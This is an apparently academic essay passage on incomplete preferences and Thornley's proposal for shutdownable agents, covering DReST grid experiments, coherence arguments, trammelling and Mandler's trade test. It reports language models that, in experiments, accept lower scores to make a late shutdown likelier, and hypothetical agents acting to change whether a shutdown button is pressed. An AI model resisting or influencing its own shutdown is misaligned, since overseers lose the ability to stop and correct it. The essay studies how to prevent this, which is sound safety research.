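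Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the basic reward if it chooses long again, and 1.69 times if it switches. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage a length would otherwise have from offering more coins.

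Thornley and colleagues use a score called neutrality to measure how evenly an agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. In the main grid, agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99, and agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20. Both groups collected at least 90% of the coins available in the lengths they chose. However, each agent was trained on only one grid.

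In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. With two training algorithms, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the new grids, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the run lengths they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. A single agent had learned to vary its run length in new settings.

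They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices. In one choice, the model has to write a policy memo and can pick a shorter run that scores 7 or 6, or a longer run that scores 10 or 8. On new kinds of task, the trained models chose the better shorter run and the better longer run about equally often, and almost never chose the worse ones. Before training, Qwen had chosen a longer run 99.5% of the time.

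In the memo example, a one-point difference between two short runs nearly always decides the choice, but a three-point difference between a short run and a long one doesn't. Noisy scores on a single scale wouldn't produce this pattern unless the model gave short runs a bonus that happened to cancel their lower score on each task.

However, varying tastes could produce the same choices. At each choice, a model could be equally likely to strongly prefer long runs or short ones, and then take the best run of the kind it prefers. It would have a complete ranking each time, and it would answer these prompts just as the trained models do.

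An experiment in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* helps to distinguish this explanation from a preferential gap, because the model can accept lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. In one example, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late shutdown with a score of 9. If it interferes, the chances become 30% and 70%, but the scores fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, although it lowers the score for each shutdown time. An agent that maximises its expected score would therefore interfere, while one that behaves as Thornley hopes never would. The imagined model with varying tastes would interfere half the time, whenever it happened to like long runs.

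| Model | Average chance of interfering, before training | After training | Prompts where interfering was the likelier choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The trained models interfered less than half the time, which is some evidence that they had learned more than a habit of randomising. They had not seen prompts like these in training, so the result is encouraging for Thornley's proposal. But the proposal requires an agent that never gives something up to influence its shutdown, and these models still would fairly often. If a model has a 23% chance of interfering each time, it has about a 93% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. A developer could prevent nearly all of this interference by always using the model's most likely answer. But the model would then stop choosing randomly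 between run lengths, so on the behavioural definition it would have a preference about how long it runs.

Whether to call this a preferential gap or trained randomisation depends partly on how we define preference. If we define it by behaviour, an agent trained to choose in the right pattern lacks a preference. The important question for safety is whether the pattern continues when the agent faces new kinds of choice, especially ones where it can give something up to change its run length.

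Thorstad objects to the pattern itself. Suppose a run lasts two steps but the agent can press a button to add three more. An agent with maximum neutrality presses the button half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time to collect coins.

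With two lengths, the loss in coins can grow without limit, but it always stays below half of what the agent could have collected. If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run offers 100, the agent collects 51 on average. That is still a large loss, and it clearly differs from what indifference would produce, since an agent that was indifferent between the short run and a long run worth 100 coins would always take the long run if it offered 101. If Thorstad is right about the loss, the forum critics are wrong to say that a gap makes no practical difference. The loss doesn't rule out varying tastes, though, because the imagined model that likes long runs half the time would lose just as many coins.

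It is also unclear how much trained agents would still randomise as the stakes rise. Thornley and colleagues ran a version of the experiment without dividing the reward by *m*. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, which means agents chose their less common length at least 11% of the time, but neutrality was lower at more extreme values. The team trained separate agents for each value, so the results don't show what a single agent would do if the longer run became more valuable after training.

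## Whether memory or redescription makes the gap disappear

Thornley's policy protects an agent by making it act on what it remembers. Each option the agent turns down removes others it might have picked later, so an agent with a long memory might end up choosing as if its preferences were complete.

Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*. The agent has incomplete preferences and a memory, but from the outside it seems to give equal value to whichever unranked options it considered first. Its preferences will look complete to people who can't control the order in which it meets its options, or who test it only after it has had long experience.

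Another commenter asked whether the agent satisfies Completeness whenever it faces a decision for the second time. Thornley answered that it doesn't. If the agent takes the egg over the album, it must then refuse the album minus a dollar, as if it preferred the egg to that option. But it can still take either the egg or the album next time, and it can take the egg even if someone adds a dollar to the album. Thornley conceded that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete once it has made a wide enough variety of decisions, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

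### What a memory hides

A slightly larger set of options makes the disagreement easier to judge. Suppose that A+ ≻ A ≻ A- and B+ ≻ B ≻ B-, and that an agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. The agent follows Thornley's policy and remembers every option it has turned down. The table compares this agent with one that is indifferent between A+ and B+, between A and B, and between A- and B-.

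| Already turned down | Now offered | Agent with gaps takes | Indifferent agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A- or B | either | B |
| A and B | A- or B | B | B |
| A and B | A or B- | A | A |
| A and B | A or B+ | either | B+ |
| A+ and B+ | A+ or B | A+ | A+ |
| A+ and B+ | A or B+ | B+ | B+ |
| A+ and B+ | A or B | neither | either |

Once the agent has turned down A and B, an observer who only makes options worse will think it indifferent between them. An observer who improves B will still find the gap, because the agent may take A over B+. After the agent has turned down A+ and B+, that test no longer reveals the gap, and the agent looks indifferent between A+ and B+. But if someone offers A++, which is better than A+, the agent may still take B+ instead. So memory hides a gap only among options no better than those the agent has already turned down, and Steiner is right only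 about an agent that has already turned down the best option of each kind it will meet.

The last row is a problem for the policy. Suppose the agent takes A+ over B+ on Monday and B+ over A+ on Tuesday, and on Wednesday only A and B are on offer. Each is worse than something the agent has turned down, so the policy forbids both, even if leaving with nothing would be far worse. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences covers only a single series of choices that the agent foresees, so it doesn't apply to an agent that still counts options it turned down in earlier decision problems.

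Thornley has since narrowed the policy in response to a similar case. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a gamble that pays $100 or nothing, and wins nothing. If someone then offers it $9, the original wording forbids it to accept, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Under the new wording, a past refusal counts only if no uncertainty has been resolved since. Wednesday's offer arguably resolves uncertainty for an agent that didn't expect it, so the narrower policy would let the agent take A or B. But the agent would also be free to show its gaps again whenever an unexpected offer came along. Steiner's objection works only if refusals carry over between separate problems, and if they do, the agent sometimes can't follow the policy at all.

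An agent that forgets, or can't see ahead, runs a risk. The commenter who asked about second decisions suggested it would do better to become indifferent wherever it had a preferential gap. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't guarantee safety either. Such an agent might pass up A because it expects a choice between A- and A+, and then find that it can have only A- or something worse.

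The commenter answered with a case in which the gap itself leaves the agent worse off. The agent first chooses between A- and B-. If it takes A-, it can then choose between A and B-, and if it takes B-, it can choose between B and A-. An indifferent agent always ends up with A or B. If an agent with gaps tosses a coin each time, it ends up with A- or B- half the time, although a different first choice would have let it get the better version of the same option. Foresight would let it avoid this, but an agent without foresight has some reason to wish its preferences were complete.

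### Would a capable agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps have an incentive to commit in advance to more complete preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

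Suppose John and David expect 30 evenings on which they have a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, and 60 other evenings on which they have an anchovy pizza and could swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap for anchovy, and David vetoes every swap for pepperoni. They could instead sign a contract in which John promises to allow swaps for anchovy and David tosses a coin to decide whether to allow swaps for pepperoni. On average, they would get 30 fewer mushroom pizzas, 30 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Each would gain 30 units of expected utility.

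The trick works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell call this "strong incompleteness", and show that a utility function fits any system without it. If they are right, capable agents will tend to remove this pattern, which is the evidence that the sweetening test uses to identify preferential gaps.

Thornley replied that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto rule, under which the agent refuses any swap that lowers its utility on either function, whatever might come later. *There are no coherence theorems* had already criticised an earlier version of this rule. Under that rule, the pair would keep mushroom even if they could swap it for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni.

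A far-sighted agent can compare whole series of trades instead. It rejects a series if another is better on one utility function and no worse on any, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. It would then swap mushroom for anchovy without a contract, and could end with either anchovy or pepperoni. A short-sighted agent would miss out on the pepperoni without knowing it, so it would have no incentive to change.

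Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their pair think ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. They think this is realistic when something far-sighted, such as a designer or a training process, shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that training could make gaps hard to preserve, but denies that this supports the original coherence argument, which was about what agents would do when they recognised their own losses.

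Thornley also points out that the benefit depends on which trades are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent takes A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, taking B would have led to an offer of A+, and half the time, taking A would have led to an offer of B+. The agent's chance of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever it commits to.

Wentworth also objected that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will meet. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If the pair think there is an even chance that someone will offer pepperoni for their anchovy, and they would accept half the time, taking anchovy now gives them a 25% chance of pepperoni. They can compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom pizza. Comparing gambles this way protects the agent from dominated choices, but it doesn't show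 that its later choices will still reveal a gap.

### Gaps over a long series of choices

Petersen studied this question in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which calls the gradual loss of gaps "trammelling". An agent is trammelled if repeated choice shrinks the set of options it finds acceptable until it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen's agents follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, which adapts a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, an agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another, and then any option that it ranks equal to one already eliminated. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. If several plans are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage.

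Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what choices it may face, or at least assigns probabilities to them. Suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. It picked arbitrarily between two plans and carried one out.

The argument doesn't apply if the agent meets choices it had never considered. For these cases Petersen proves two main results, assuming that chance plays no part:

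- If the new choices offer no new final outcomes, the agent can still pick arbitrarily among the outcomes it originally found acceptable.
- If new outcomes appear, some trammelling can occur, but there is a limit to it. Sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two in different classes. The agent can always pick arbitrarily among the best outcomes of the different classes.

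The second result also requires both preference and comparability to be transitive. Comparability isn't transitive for someone who can't rank the egg against the album but would choose the egg over the album if it came with a billion dollars. That person can compare the egg with the egg plus the money, and the egg plus the money with the album, but not the egg with the album. A POST agent fits the result much better, because if it can rank any two trajectories of the same length, each length forms its own class.

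However, an arbitrary pick between the best outcomes isn't enough to reveal a gap. The agent in the table can still choose either A+ or B+ after turning both down, and so can an indifferent agent. To find the gap, an observer must improve either A+ or B+ again.

Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The pizza example supports this. Suppose the pair plan to do what their contract would have achieved, always swapping mushroom for anchovy and swapping anchovy for pepperoni half the time. If we give John's utilities a weight of one third and David's two thirds, anchovy and pepperoni both come to 7/3 and mushroom to 4/3. The plan is therefore what we would expect of a single agent that is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni and prefers both to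 mushroom. More generally, in finite problems where the agent can randomise between plans, any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions.

Petersen replied that what matters is which plans the agent finds acceptable before it picks one. If it finds several acceptable, it has no reason to spend anything to make one more likely than another, which is what Thornley's shutdown proposal needs. Petersen also gave a case that no single complete ranking predicts. From A, A+ and B, the agent may take either A+ or B. From A+, B and B+, it may take A+, though we would expect an agent that was indifferent between A+ and B to always take B+.

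Another commenter thought that gaps could still give an agent a motive to interfere. Suppose the agent can either keep A or swap it for B, which it can later swap for A+. It will always give up A at the first step, despite the gap between A and B. If the button is pressed in one case and not in the other, the agent will act to change whether it is pressed. Petersen answered that A+ and B are both acceptable results, so the agent has no reason to favour either, but the agent still has a motive to take the first step.

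Thornley tentatively answers that trammelling can turn a gap into a strict preference but can't reverse a strict preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown leaves the agent with less at every possible length of run, it already prefers not to resist, and trammelling can't change that. This answer fails if the agent can sometimes resist without giving anything up, for instance because it has spare computing time. Petersen had not yet worked out how Dynamic Strong Maximality combines with Thornley's other conditions. Wentworth's question of whether a capable agent's choices would keep revealing a gap also remained open.

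### Harmless trades and harmful ones

Mandler (2009), in the economics paper *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, agrees with the forum critics that a single choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap. In a series of trades, though, an agent can swap options it is indifferent between without ending up worse off, while swapping unranked options can leave it with something worse than it had at the start.

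Mandler (2025) turns this into a test in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*. An agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same options are better than each and exactly the same options are worse. Equivalently, swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. Suppose someone has a gap between the egg and the album. If they start with the album, swapping it for the egg less a dollar is harmless. But if they start with the egg and first swap it for the album, the two trades together cost them a dollar. So they weren't indifferent between the egg and the album.

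An agent that follows Thornley's policy never completes the harmful series, so an observer will never see it take the loss. But the observer can compare copies of the agent with different pasts. A copy that started with the album will sometimes swap it for the egg less a dollar, while a copy that gave up the egg to get the album will always refuse. An indifferent agent would refuse in both cases. The memory that prevents the loss therefore also produces evidence of the gap, provided the observer can test such copies, which is much easier with software than with people.

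### Redescribing the outcomes

A critic could explain the two copies without positing a gap by saying that they face different outcomes. One can have the egg less a dollar after giving up the egg, and the other can have the egg less a dollar without having given up anything. A complete ranking can treat these outcomes differently.

But adding past refusals to the outcomes isn't enough. Even an agent that has never refused anything takes A over A- and picks arbitrarily between B and either of them, and no complete, transitive ranking of the three fits those choices. The critic must also include what else was on offer, so that taking B when A was available counts as a different outcome from taking B when A- was. Once outcomes are whole histories of offers and choices, a complete ranking fits any behaviour, because we can rank all the histories the agent might produce equally, and above all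 the others.

Lucius Bushnaq, who endorsed Steiner's objection, held a view that leads naturally to this move. In his view, when we apply decision theory we treat an agent as a black box and ask only whether we can consistently describe its actions as maximising a utility function. It doesn't matter to him whether the agent has all its preferences stored in advance or makes up its mind as it goes along.

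Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it has paid to end up where it started, and we should expect a more capable version to stop. If they are about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. Coherence arguments are supposed to predict that agents will change their behaviour to avoid dominated strategies, so anyone making such an argument needs to specify what the agent's preferences are about. Once that is specified, we can observe from an agent's behaviour that it violates Completeness, without knowing its algorithm.

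This seems a decisive reply to Bushnaq's use of the black box. If every pattern of behaviour counts as maximising utility, no agent needs to change, and the coherence argument yields no predictions. Some defenders of coherence arguments also reject Bushnaq's view. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* holds that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, and that an incoherent agent will face pressure to change even if its behaviour looks coherent.

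One can still define preference by behaviour. Preferring one outcome to another then means, roughly, that one chooses it, or would choose it, when offered both. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends economists' use of this definition against philosophers who think preferences must be mental states. The definition lets us apply the same theory to people who act from habit, impulse or long deliberation, and even to rats and pigeons, without settling what goes on in their heads.

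A behaviourist of this kind can accept preferential gaps, because a gap can be a pattern in what an agent would choose, including in choices it never gets to make. An agent whose memory now stops it from taking A over B+ might still be disposed to take B+ over A++, even if nobody ever offers it that pair.

But a behaviourist can't infer preferences from bodily movements alone. Thoma accepts that the description of the options must fit what the agent believes or perceives about them. Otherwise a change of belief would look like an inconsistent preference. If someone takes the left-hand mug when they think it holds coffee, and the right-hand mug when they think the coffee is in that one, we should say they chose coffee both times.

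This requirement allows outcomes to be described by their history. Thoma thinks the outcomes in decision theory are usually very specific, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate. An agent that remembers giving up the egg can tell that history apart from others, so a critic may include it in the description of the outcome.

The critic then has to use the same description to predict new choices. As Petersen told a commenter, we can always explain a choice afterwards, and the hard part is predicting the next one. We can't use a ranking that treats each option differently on every menu to predict what the agent will choose from a new menu. The hypothesis of a gap does allow a prediction, since it implies that the agent will never take A when A+ is available but may take B whether the alternative is A or A+.

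The commenter agreed that gaps help with prediction, but replied that if a complete ranking can always explain an agent's choices afterwards, we might as well build an agent with that ranking. An agent with a complete ranking of whole histories would give Thornley most of what the shutdown proposal needs. If it behaves just like an agent with gaps between trajectories, it will leave the shutdown button alone in the same cases. Thornley proved that an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between a short trajectory and at most one of a ranked set of long ones. That proof doesn't apply here, because it covers only agents that rank the trajectories themselves, regardless of what else was on offer.
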